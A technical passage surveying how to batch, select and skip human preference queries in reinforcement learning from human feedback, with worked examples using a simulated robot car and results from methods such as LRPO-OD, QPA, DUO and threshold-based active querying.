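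$$\frac{d}{\ln(1+C)}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T\ell^2}{\lambda d}\right)$$

batches. For example, take ten features, $C = 1$, $\lambda = 2$, $\ell = 1$ and 1,000 iterations. The determinant starts at $2^{10}$. A thousand answered queries add at most 1,000 to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant is largest if they add 100 to each, which gives $102^{10}$. It can therefore grow by a factor of at most $51^{10}$, or about $2^{56.7}$. Since each batch at least doubles it, there can be at most 56 batches.

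The table shows the effect of $C$ in this example.

| $C$ | Most batches possible | Average pairs per batch, at least | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 412 | 2.4 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 56 | 18 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 28 | 36 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 18 | 56 | 2.83 |

Increasing $C$ from 0.1 to 1 removes up to 356 batches and raises the bound by about a third, whereas increasing it from 3 to 7 removes only ten more batches and raises the bound by 41%. A value between 1 and 3 therefore seems sensible unless each extra batch is very expensive to arrange.

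The batches also grow during training, much as Biyik and colleagues suggested. If the pairs cover all ten features evenly, two pairs are enough to double the determinant at the start, but near the end it takes almost 70. This is because each answer changes the estimate much less late in training than it does early on.

For the robot car, with six features, the same settings and 200 trajectories in 100 pairs, the bound is 19 batches, close to the constant schedule's 20 rounds. But the 200 trajectories would cover only the pairs people might compare, and LRPO-OD also trains a new policy in every iteration, which takes far more driving. Waiting saves people's time but not computing time or environment steps, so the method suits a simulator much better than a real car.

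### Picking queries from the store

When a round opens, the program can ask about only some of the stored pairs. LRPO-OD selects queries by D-optimal design, a statistical method that maximizes $\det V$. Finding the best selection is a hard search problem, so the program again adds one query at a time, choosing whichever raises the determinant most. Each further query of the same kind raises $\ln\det V$ by less than the one before. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, adding queries one at a time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible $\ln\det V$.

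Suppose the car has two features, speed and smoothness, and $V$ starts at twice the identity matrix, with a determinant of 4. The store holds three pairs, with feature differences of $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.9)$, and people have time for two queries. On its own, either speed pair would raise the determinant to $3 \times 2 = 6$, while the smoothness pair would raise it to $2 \times 2.81 = 5.62$. The two individually best queries are therefore both about speed, and together they raise the determinant to $4 \times 2 = 8$. The step-by-step method picks one speed pair first, then picks the smoothness pair because it raises the determinant further than a second speed pair would, to $3 \times 2.81 = 8.43$.

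If people have time for more, the program keeps adding queries until the determinant is at least as large as it would be with one answer for every stored pair. This can take far fewer queries than asking about every pair. Suppose the store holds $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and six pairs of almost identical clips, each with a difference of $(0.2,0)$. Asking about all eight pairs would give a determinant of $3.24 \times 3 = 9.72$. Asking about the first two gives 9, and asking about the first one again gives 12, so the program can stop after three queries instead of eight. No algorithm can save this many queries in every case, because keeping regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ takes on the order of $T$ queries in the worst case.

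A repeated query is useful only if the second answer is independent of the first. Someone who sees the same two clips again a minute later will probably remember their first answer, so the engineer should send the repeat to another person or ask about a similar pair.

A more serious weakness is that $\det V$ does not depend on how predictable an answer is. Suppose one pair has a true reward difference of 2, and a second pair differs in the same way but twice as much, so its reward difference is 4. The second pair adds four times as much to $V$. But people will choose its better trajectory 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the first pair, and by the $p(1-p)$ rule its answer gives about a third less information. The regret bound accounts for this through $\kappa$, but the selection does not correct for it. The advantage of the simpler matrix is that the program can update it with little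 computation after each pair. The scores that Biyik and colleagues use fall when an answer is predictable, which is a good reason to prefer them if computing time allows.

### The cart-pole test

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also compares three versions of the method on its cart-pole task: one that asks in every iteration, one that waits and asks about every stored pair, and the full algorithm, which waits and selects which of those pairs to ask about. Each version ran ten times for 30 iterations with $C = 1$. In every iteration, the program collected five trajectories from each of the two policies, so a run could use at most 150 queries.

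All three versions performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which received that reward about 4.9 million times. The full algorithm performed best and used significantly fewer queries than the other two. Most of this reduction presumably comes from choosing among the stored pairs, since the second version also waits. The full algorithm also needed the fewest queries when the agent only explored during training.

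This evidence is encouraging but limited. Balancing a pole is one of the easiest tasks in reinforcement learning, and a full run of 30 iterations took less than three minutes. A program generated the labels from the true reward, so the test could not measure how much waiting time batches save people, which is their main practical benefit, or whether people find the selected pairs harder to judge. The experiment also set $\lambda$ to 1, just outside the range that the theory covers. This probably made little difference, but it means the result does not directly test the guarantee.

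### Freezing the policy while a batch fills

LRPO-OD keeps trying new policies while it waits for answers. A simpler plan is to freeze the policy, gather $B$ pairs, and send them all out together for human answers. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) considers this plan for a method that has no reward model. The agent compares each new trajectory with other recent ones, and the trajectory's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper states that the method keeps its no-regret guarantee if $B$ is below order $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. No-regret means that the average regret per iteration, measured here in lost comparisons instead of lost reward, falls towards zero as training continues.

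This limit appears in one sentence of an appendix, without a proof, but a standard calculation shows roughly how much batching increases regret. With batches of $B$, the policy changes only $T/B$ times. If regret grows like the square root of the number of changes, and each change affects $B$ iterations, total regret is about $B\sqrt{T/B} = \sqrt{BT}$, and average regret per iteration is about $\sqrt{B/T}$. Over 10,000 iterations, the average is about 0.01 with single queries, 0.1 with batches of 100, and 0.32 with batches of 1,000. By this calculation, the average still falls to zero as $T$ grows, even with batches somewhat larger than $\sqrt{T}$, so the limit looks like a safe choice rather than a point beyond which learning fails.

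For 600 queries, $\sqrt{T}$ is about 24, so the car's rounds of 30 are about the right size. The result gives no constant, so we can't use it to tell whether 20 would be better than 30. We can also infer little from it about large neural networks, and the paper's main experiments query a program continuously instead of in batches. The paper's practical version would require many human labels, because it compares each trajectory with 10 to 100 others. With 30 comparisons each, the car's 600 labels would cover only 20 trajectories.

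LRPO-OD's guarantee allows much larger batches in long runs. With the settings of the earlier example and a million iterations, it needs at most 156 batches, which average at least 6,400 pairs, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. LRPO-OD can wait longer between batches because it assumes a linear reward and keeps generating varied behaviour while it waits. A frozen policy may fill a large batch with near-copies of the same trajectory.

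The same trade-off appears in dueling bandits, a simpler problem with no trajectories and no policy to train. The agent repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, such as two headlines, and learns which one a person prefers. If each of ten options is its own feature, the LRPO-OD bound allows at most 66 batches for 1,000 comparisons, again with $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. The paper presents its algorithm as the first to ask queries in parallel during online preference-based learning, even in settings as simple as dueling bandits. The claim is narrow because Biyik and colleagues had already asked queries in parallel, though they learned from random trajectories and did not train a policy between batches. Swamy and colleagues had also described batched queries a year earlier.

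### Setting and checking the car's batch size

If the car's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the engineer can use the determinant to decide when to ask. With a neural reward model, a practical compromise is to split each 30-query round into three batches of ten and refit only the reward model between them. The car does not have to drive again because the policy stays the same. If preparing a batch takes about 35 seconds, the two extra batches add just over a minute to a three-minute session. If three people are answering at once, it is simpler to send all 30 queries together and use one of the methods above to keep them varied.

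The engineer can measure how much a batch repeats itself before anyone answers it, by comparing the information in the whole batch with the total for its queries taken separately:

$$\frac{\ln\det\!\big(V+\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\big)-\ln\det V}{\sum_i\big[\ln\det(V+x_i x_i^\top)-\ln\det V\big]}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the queries hardly overlap. In the two-feature example, the speed pair and the smoothness pair give a ratio of 1, two speed pairs give 0.85, and ten speed pairs give 0.44. The same ten speed pairs would give 0.98 if $V$ had grown to 200 times the identity matrix, because by then each answer adds only a little and the tenth adds almost as much as the first. So a batch that is wasteful in the first round can be reasonable in the last. For a neural reward model, the values the network computes just before its final output can serve as rough features.

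Once the answers to a batch of 30 queries arrive, the engineer can fit the reward model to half of them and predict the other half. If the model was unsure about those 15 answers before the batch but now predicts nearly all of them confidently and correctly, 15 queries would probably have been enough. If several people share a batch, a few queries should go to all of them. Frequent disagreement on easy pairs suggests that they want different things, and the engineer should clarify the instructions before sending another batch.

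## Choosing which behaviour to ask about

After ten rounds, the robot car has stored 100 trajectories. The program can form 4,950 pairs from them, but the person will label only 30. Most selection rules are designed to pick the pairs whose answers would correct the reward model most. A pair's value also depends on when the person sees it. Suppose the car keeps circling in one corner in the third round. Comparing the circling with a clumsy approach to the goal would then be very useful. By the tenth round the car never enters the corner, so the same comparison would hardly change how it drives, even if the reward model's prediction is still uncertain.

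### Disagreement between reward models

The best-known rule uses an ensemble, a group of reward models fitted to the same labels. These are often three neural networks with different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar for clips that resemble labelled ones and to differ for other clips. The program draws a large random sample of pairs, uses each network to calculate the probability that the person will prefer the first clip, and selects the pairs for which this probability has the highest variance across the networks.

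| Pair | Three predictions | Mean | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.85, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

If it could ask only two queries, the program would pick D and A. A related rule, entropy selection, picks the pairs whose mean prediction is closest to ½, so it ranks A and B equally. But in pair B all three networks expect the person to find the clips equally good, so the answer would be close to random. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that entropy selection burdens people with inherently hard comparisons. It uses the range instead of the variance because the range suits small ensembles, which would rank A ahead of D.

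Results are mixed on whether any of these methods beats choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement helped on B-Pref's four-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues used it in their full method, but it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no advantage over random choice in Atari games, and neither did Yang and colleagues on stored robot-arm data.

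Choosing queries by disagreement has worked better where there is no policy to improve. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to learn a world model, which predicts how an environment responds to actions. Querying the transitions on which an ensemble disagreed roughly halved the final error on a small sliding-tile puzzle, with 100,000 labels in both cases. This is one result on a different problem, but it suggests that disagreement finds the gaps in a model. Disagreement may work less well in preference-based training because filling those gaps doesn't always help the agent.

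### Query-policy misalignment

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a query can improve the reward model overall without changing the current policy, because it may concern states the policy no longer visits.

The first demonstration used an agent that moves as a point across a square towards a goal. The PEBBLE algorithm trained it with only eight labels, one per session, on clips of five steps. Random selection and disagreement-based selection both tended to pick clips from outside the area the current policy visited. When the program picked recent clips instead, the agent learned much faster. The learned reward differed from the true one, but it discouraged detours more strictly, as the agent needed at that stage.

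PEBBLE was tested on three simulated tasks, two with a walking robot and one with a running cheetah. Calculations at each session showed that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE selected. Choosing clips only from recent trajectories made their actions more likely under the current policy and clearly improved performance, with no other change to the algorithm.

A short bound shows why accuracy near the current policy matters. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error per step on the states and actions the policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the error the agent makes, on those same states, when it estimates future reward under the learned reward model. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then

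$$\text{average error in the estimated value} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the value. Errors in the corner that the car no longer visits do not affect the bound. However, the bound covers only how accurately the agent values its current behaviour, and to improve, the agent must also judge actions it rarely takes.

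Misalignment cannot explain every failure of disagreement-based selection. Hu and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise in algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, since their clips are already recent. Christiano and colleagues used such algorithms, so something else must have impaired performance on their tasks. One possibility is that a few networks estimate uncertainty too crudely.

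### Asking only about recent trajectories

The remedy, called QPA (query-policy alignment), adds about 20 lines of code to PEBBLE. The program keeps a separate pool of the newest trajectories, usually ten, and draws random pairs of clips from it. It needs only one reward model, which saves computing time when the model is large. The agent also draws half of its training data from this pool, so that it trains where the reward model is most accurate. The program then cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them the same label.

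The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, which used disagreement and a pool of up to 100 trajectories. A scripted teacher answered the queries using the true reward. Scores are success rates for the drawer task and average returns for the other tasks.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
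| Cheetah running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |

On the first two tasks, QPA with 60 labels did better than PEBBLE with more than twice as many. QPA's advantage generally shrinks as the label budget grows, except for the humanoid, which neither method could train with 5,000 labels. Each score averages only five runs, which varied widely. The difference between the methods is about six standard errors for walking with 60 labels, but only about one for four-legged running with 1,000 labels.

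The table also overstates the effect of selection alone, because QPA makes three changes at once. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but the full result required combining them with recent training steps. Shorter clips helped in most cases.

The pool can be too large or too small. On the four-legged running task, a pool of 50 trajectories did not help, presumably because too many of the clips came from older policies. A pool of five sometimes helped little, perhaps because clips from so few trajectories look alike. Ten worked well on most tasks, but the robot-arm tasks used 30 or 60. The car produces ten trajectories between rounds, so the latest ten are a natural pool.

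Two people also supplied 100 labels on the cheetah task, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The labellers were members of the research team, so this is a weaker test than one with outsiders.

### What later methods add

Recency is only a rough guide to relevance. If the car returns to a driving style from six rounds ago, clips from that round become useful again, but a pool of ten trajectories no longer holds them. Feng and colleagues therefore score every stored trajectory by how likely the current policy $\pi$ is to take the same actions:

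$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The program weights each trajectory by how far its score is above the average, and gives those below the average a weight of zero. Suppose four trajectories score −100, −120, −180 and −200. The average is −150, so the first two are 50 and 30 above it. The program samples them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time and never samples the others. It then pairs the sampled trajectories, discards pairs for which all the reward models rank the same clip higher, and keeps those with the widest range of predictions. Finally, it removes near-duplicates from the batch.

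DUO was tested with budgets of 200 labels for two-legged walking and cheetah running, 1,000 for four-legged walking, and 400 to 10,000 for four robot-arm tasks. It beat QPA, PEBBLE and three other methods on most of these tasks, but came slightly behind QPA on cheetah running. All the methods ended at a similar level on door opening, but DUO needed about 2,760 labels, while the others used nearly their whole budget.

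Part of DUO's advantage came from timing. Its last step removes some queries from every session, so the budget lasts longer and the labels cover later behaviour. On the four-legged task, Feng and colleagues stretched the other methods' schedules to match DUO's. Those methods all improved, although DUO stayed ahead. Any comparison of selection rules can mislead if one rule also changes when labels are collected.

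A person familiar with the task then trained two agents, giving 150 answers to each, to make a four-legged robot stand and wave its right hind leg. The DUO agent succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand. The difference is striking, but it is based on one person's answers and apparently one trained agent per method.

Ni and colleagues look for clips that people can compare easily. Their program, SENIOR, estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. The positions cluster densely when the arm hardly moves, so the program keeps the 30% of pairs whose positions are most spread out. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and selects the pairs whose directions differ most. It would favour a pair showing an arm reaching left and then up over a pair showing a hovering arm, however much the reward models disagreed about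 the hovering pair.

On six robot-arm tasks with 250 to 1,000 labels, SENIOR raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86%, and it reached 97% when built on a stronger algorithm. These results reflect both SENIOR's clip selection and its exploration method, though clip selection also helped when tested separately.

The same experiment is the best evidence against relying on recency. QPA averaged 53% success, no better than PEBBLE, which here used entropy selection. It did better on three tasks and worse on two. It raised success at pressing a handle from 42% to 80%, but lowered success at closing a window from 60% to 26%. Recent clips are of little use if they show a robot arm that barely moves, which may be common early in training.

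*UBP2* relies least on recency, ranking pairs from the whole store. The agent plans with a learned world model, favouring actions with high predicted reward or uncertain outcomes. Each pair's score is the ensemble's average probability that the first clip is preferred, plus the standard deviation of those probabilities. On ten robot-arm tasks, with 500 to 10,000 labels, the success rate averaged over training was 76.1%. It fell to 69.3% without the selection rule and to 62.6% without any of the features that favour uncertainty. More than a third of the selection rule's contribution came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where results varied a lot between runs.

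It is not obvious why this score works. Pair A in the earlier example would score 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83. A pair for which all three networks predicted 0.95 would score 0.95, so the program would rank it higher even though its answer is nearly certain. Listing the same two clips in the opposite order would lower that score to 0.05. The rule did beat disagreement and entropy selection on difficult tasks, but the experiments did not include QPA, so they cannot show whether searching the whole store is better than searching recent trajectories.

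### What recent clips leave out

A reward model trained only on recent clips may be inaccurate for what the policy does next. Suppose the car has learned to reach the goal slowly along the left side of a car park. All ten recent trajectories follow this route, so the person's answers refine the reward for driving on the left. Further training then leads the policy to a faster route past some pedestrians. No label covers that route, and the car may use it for a whole round before anyone sees it.

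*PB²* (2025) describes how this can get worse over time. An agent with a single policy often settles early on one kind of behaviour and then produces increasingly similar clips. People answer less consistently when the differences are small, which adds errors to a reward model already trained on too little variety. The paper proposes training a population of agents instead. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that work on choosing better queries has neglected how little behaviour the labelled clips cover.

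In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept the case for relevant queries but try to reduce the harm they can cause. Their method, PoLiCER, selects clips by their likelihood under the current policy, much as DUO does. They warn that this alone gives guidance that is too local. The reward model overfits to early labels, and the agent then overestimates how good some behaviour is. PoLiCER therefore monitors the agent's estimates of future reward and uses them to decide when to reset the reward model and the network that makes those estimates. They report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on walking and robot-arm tasks. A reset can undo habits learned from early labels, but it adds no information about whether people would approve of behaviour they have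 never seen.

Hu and colleagues reply that the learning algorithm should explore and the queries should guide whatever it finds. Their agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and removing this bonus hurt performance. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored clips did worse than using only recent ones.

That experiment leaves the question open, because the worry is about behaviour the policy has yet to reach, and the store mostly contains behaviour it has left behind. A better test would take some of its clips from slightly altered versions of the current policy, such as one that occasionally makes the car try a different turn. For the robot car, a few of the 30 queries in each round could serve this purpose and would require only a little extra driving.

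The 20% and 50% tests also don't show what happens when a recent clip is paired with an older one. Such a pair still trains the reward model on current behaviour, and the person can compare the recent clip with something clearly different. Until someone tests this directly, it seems reasonable to draw both clips from the newest round for most pairs and to match a new clip with an older one for a few.

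### Choosing by effect on behaviour

Recency and likelihood are indirect ways to find queries that matter to the policy. A more direct method is to choose queries whose answers would change what the agent does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The usual approach selects queries for the information they give about the reward's parameters, but many parameter settings lead to the same behaviour, so labels that distinguish between them are wasted.

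For example, suppose each second saved is worth 1 point to the person, and driving across a flower bed carries a penalty of either 10 or 50 points. The person also may or may not want the car to brake gently. The engineer considers the four possible rewards equally likely. The first query compares a car that crosses the flower bed with one that drives around it and arrives 30 seconds later. A reliable answer shows whether the penalty is 10 or 50. The second query compares gentle braking with hard braking. Each answer rules out two of the four rewards, so each query gives exactly one bit of information about the parameters.

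Suppose that crossing the flower bed saves at most 5 seconds over the best route around it. The trained car will avoid the bed whether the penalty is 10 or 50, so the answer to the first query doesn't change its behaviour. The answer to the second determines how the car brakes on every run. A rule that counts only information about the parameters would rate the two queries equally.

Ellis and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they rank behaviours in the same order or lead to the same choices, and they select queries that identify the right group of equivalent rewards. In their experiments on a synthetic problem, an assistive robot and language data, this worked better than selecting queries by the usual measure of information. However, it can require a lot of computation. A related 2021 method by Lindner and colleagues selects queries for what they reveal about the best policy,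 and Feng and colleagues describe it as promising but computationally demanding. For a large neural policy, the program may have to train a new policy for each plausible reward to find out whether the policies behave differently. For the car, which has six features and a fast simulator, this may be practical once per round.

### How selection limits the schedule

Selecting recent clips works only if rounds are frequent. With 20 rounds, the car produces ten trajectories between sessions. If the pool holds the ten newest trajectories, its clips are on average about five trajectories old when the person sees them, and about 15 old when the next labels arrive. With five rounds of 120 labels, the car produces 40 trajectories between sessions, so the same clips are about 45 trajectories old when the next labels arrive. A pool of ten would also leave out three quarters of the driving since the previous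 session. An engineer who can arrange only five sessions should use a larger pool, even though some of the clips will be old.

Labelling also has to continue for longer, because a reward model that is accurate only near the current policy needs new labels whenever the policy changes. On the four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving when the labels ran out. When Hu and colleagues supplied more labels and spread them over the whole run, QPA often kept its lead, and on the running task it finished with a higher score. This is another reason to save some of the car's 600 labels for the last rounds.

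Queries can become outdated after the program has selected them. If a batch waits over a weekend while the car keeps training, the person will judge driving that the car may no longer do. The program should choose the pairs when the person sits down to answer, or stop training until the answers arrive.

### Measuring staleness

The likelihood that Hu and colleagues plotted can also be used as a routine check before sending each batch. The program averages $\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all the steps in the selected clips, then does the same for clips from a few new runs of the current policy. If the selected clips have a much lower average, the batch is stale. Small gaps matter because they add up over a clip. A gap of 0.1 per step makes the actions in a 50-step clip about 150 times less likely. The engineer can compare two sets of new clips to see how large a gap arises by chance.

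The average per step is safer than the total for a whole trajectory, because the car's runs end at different times and totals depend on length. The comparison with new clips also has to be repeated every round, because the policy's scores change, even for its own behaviour, as it becomes more deterministic.

Likelihood measures whether the policy would take the same actions in the same places, but not whether it would go to those places. The car might still turn left in the abandoned corner if someone put it there. The engineer can catch this by measuring the distance from each selected clip's positions to the nearest positions in the newest trajectories. If half of the clips come from parts of the car park that the car no longer enters, the pool is too old, even if the clips have high likelihood.

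After the person answers the queries and the reward model is refit, the engineer can again count how many of its predictions changed, this time separately for 100 pairs of new clips and 100 pairs of old ones. If 20 predictions change for the old pairs and only two for the new ones, the labels have mostly affected predictions about driving the agent has abandoned. The predictions for the new pairs may have changed little because they were already right, so the person should label a few of those pairs before the engineer changes the selection rule.

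## Skipping queries whose answer is already predictable

Selection rules rank the available pairs, so they always fill a round's 30 queries, even if the reward model would learn almost nothing from the last 20. A threshold rule tests each pair separately and uses a label only if the pair passes. One of the car's rounds might then use all 30 labels and another only five, so the engineer can save the other 25 for behaviour that appears later.

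Most threshold rules, like selection by disagreement, measure the reward model's uncertainty about the probability that a person will prefer one option in a pair, rather than uncertainty about which option the person will choose. They therefore also skip a pair when the model already estimates with high confidence that this probability is about 50%.

### A test for a single pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) develops a threshold test for contextual dueling bandits, a version of dueling bandits in which each pair of options belongs to a new situation that earlier choices do not affect. For the car, a situation might be a junction with five possible manoeuvres. The reward is again a weighted sum of $d$ features, and $x$ is the difference between the two options' features.

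As in REGIME, a matrix $\Sigma$ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and gains $xx^\top$ with every label. The program asks only if

$$\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x} > \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a threshold that the engineer chooses. Anyone copying the method should note that the printed algorithm omits the inverse, although the explanation beside it includes it. Without the inverse, the program would ask most about what it already knows best.

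Suppose the features are speed and smoothness, $\Sigma$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.3. A pair that differs by 1 in speed alone scores $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the program skips it, but it requests a label for a pair that differs by 1 in smoothness alone, which scores $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. Each label for a pair like this adds 1 to the smoothness entry. After seven labels the score is $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.302$, still above the threshold, but after eight it is $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$, and the program skips these pairs too.

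A pair that differs by only 0.5 in smoothness scores 0.25, so the program skips it from the start, even though its estimate of the smoothness weight is still very uncertain. The answer would reveal little about the weight, and choosing the worse of two such similar options would do little harm.

The program can update a matrix before anyone answers, as in LRPO-OD, so ten nearly identical pairs in one batch need not all pass the test. The test also makes queries less frequent over time without a formula for the schedule, because almost every pair passes at first, but later mostly pairs that show something new pass.

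However long the agent runs, the test limits the total number of labels, because each label multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by more than $1+\Gamma^2$. With six features, differences no longer than 1, and $\Sigma$ starting at the identity, a threshold of 0.3 allows at most 265 labels and a threshold of 0.15 at most 1,487. The general formula in Ji and colleagues' proof is looser, giving about 2,460 for a threshold of 0.3. Real totals could be much lower than these limits. If every pair differed by 1 in a single feature, the program would make only 66 queries at 0.3 and 264 at 0.15. A pilot is therefore a better way to set the threshold than calculating it from the limit.

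### When skipping costs nothing

Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best options in any situation. Ji and colleagues show that if $\Delta$ is positive and the threshold is low enough, skipping queries does not reduce the reward earned.

In each iteration, their program draws one option at random for comparison. It then estimates how much better every other option is than this one and adds a margin of $\rho\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$, with $\rho$ large enough for the margin to cover the estimation error with high probability. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. When the margin covers the error, each option's total is at least its true advantage over the random option and exceeds it by at most twice the margin.

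If the chosen pair scores at most $\Gamma$, the chosen option's total exceeds its true reward by at most $2\rho\Gamma$. The best option's total is no higher than the chosen option's, so the chosen option's true reward falls short of the best by at most $2\rho\Gamma$. Suppose the engineer has set $\Gamma$ so that $2\rho\Gamma < \Delta$. Every inferior option falls short by at least $\Delta$, so the chosen option must be the best, and the agent loses no reward by taking it without asking.

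Since $\rho$ grows roughly like $\sqrt d$, the threshold has to be of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$. The limit on labels is of order $d/\Gamma^2$, which gives

$$\text{queries} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right), \qquad \text{regret} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right).$$

Neither bound grows with the number of iterations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on queries is $d^2/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap $\Delta$ quadruples it. With six features ($d = 6$), the bound is 144 for a gap of 0.5 and 3,600 for a gap of 0.1.

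This regret counts only the agent's chosen option. The random comparison option may be terrible, which is harmless if a person only reads two suggestions, but not if a real car has to execute both.

The engineer also has to know $\Delta$ to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but with human teachers each attempt would probably need its own labels. And if the car can choose any steering angle, there is always another angle only slightly worse than the best. The smallest gap is then effectively zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

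### The worst case

No algorithm can guarantee both low regret and so few queries on every problem. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that if an algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on every problem, then on some problem its number of queries grows in proportion to $T$. Here $A$ is the number of options and $T$ is the number of iterations.

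This is consistent with a bound that doesn't depend on $T$, because the difficult problem changes with $T$. Its gap is $\Delta = \sqrt{A/T}$, so it requires on the order of $A/\Delta^2 = T$ queries.

| Iterations | Gap in the difficult problem (two options) | $A/\Delta^2$ for that gap | $A/\Delta^2$ for a fixed gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

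Ji, He and Gu assume a fixed positive gap, which excludes the difficult problems. Under this assumption, the number of necessary queries levels off as the agent keeps running.

Tiny reward gaps require so many queries because people's answers barely reflect them. Under Bradley–Terry, it takes about 80,000 answers to establish a reward difference of 0.014, 200 times as many as for a difference of 0.2. At a gap of 0.014, each wrong guess adds little regret, but without many answers the agent can't rule out a gap several times larger. With a gap that large, 10,000 wrong guesses would exceed the regret bound the agent is supposed to guarantee.

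Sekhari and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't require the gap as an input. It keeps every candidate preference function that fits the answers so far and finds the option each one ranks first. If that option is the same for all of them, the algorithm chooses it without querying the human, because any remaining disagreement, such as over the size of the flower-bed penalty, doesn't affect what the car does.

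The saving in queries depends on close calls being rare. For problems without a fixed gap between the best two options, Sekhari and colleagues count the iterations $T_\epsilon$ in which those options differ by at most $\epsilon$. Their bound on queries then includes a term of about $T_\epsilon^2/A$, where $A$ is the number of options. With two options and 10,000 iterations, 50 close calls add about 1,250 queries to the bound. But 200 close calls add about 20,000, more than the 10,000 queries made by asking every time, so the bound no longer guarantees any saving.

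The method also extends to tasks with $H$ steps by running a separate copy for each step. The expert compares two actions by how well each would turn out if the expert then took over. Running separate copies multiplies the bound on queries by $H$, so this approach suits short tasks better than long drives.

### Asking when sampled reward models disagree

Keeping track of every candidate that fits the answers usually takes too much computation. Wu and Sun use random samples instead, and their method applies to whole trajectories. In each iteration the program runs the latest policy and the one before it, which makes it less likely that the two trajectories will be nearly identical. It then draws pairs of reward models, $r$ and $r'$, from those that plausibly fit the labels, and asks only if their predictions differ enough on average:

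$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,(r(\tau_0)-r(\tau_1))-(r'(\tau_0)-r'(\tau_1))\,\big| > \epsilon.$$

Suppose three sampled models predict that the first trajectory is ahead by 3, 1 and −1. Their pairwise differences are 2, 4 and 2, which average 2.7. If the models had predicted 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, the average would be 0.13. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the program queries the human in the first case and skips the query in the second.

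For a linear reward, this is the same test as Ji, He and Gu's with a different threshold. Wu and Sun draw the weights from a normal distribution with covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}$, so the average disagreement is $\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$, or about $1.13\sigma$ times the earlier score. Sampling also works for rewards with no matrix to invert. For neural reward models, an engineer could use ensemble members as a rough substitute for the samples.

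The threshold $\epsilon$ controls the tradeoff between regret and the number of queries. If the engineer sets it to $T^{-q}$, with $q$ between 0 and ½, regret is of order $T^{1-q}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{2q}$. The table shows these orders of magnitude for 10,000 iterations.

| $q$ | Threshold $\epsilon$ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
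| 0.4 | 0.025 | 251 | 1,585 |
| ½ | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

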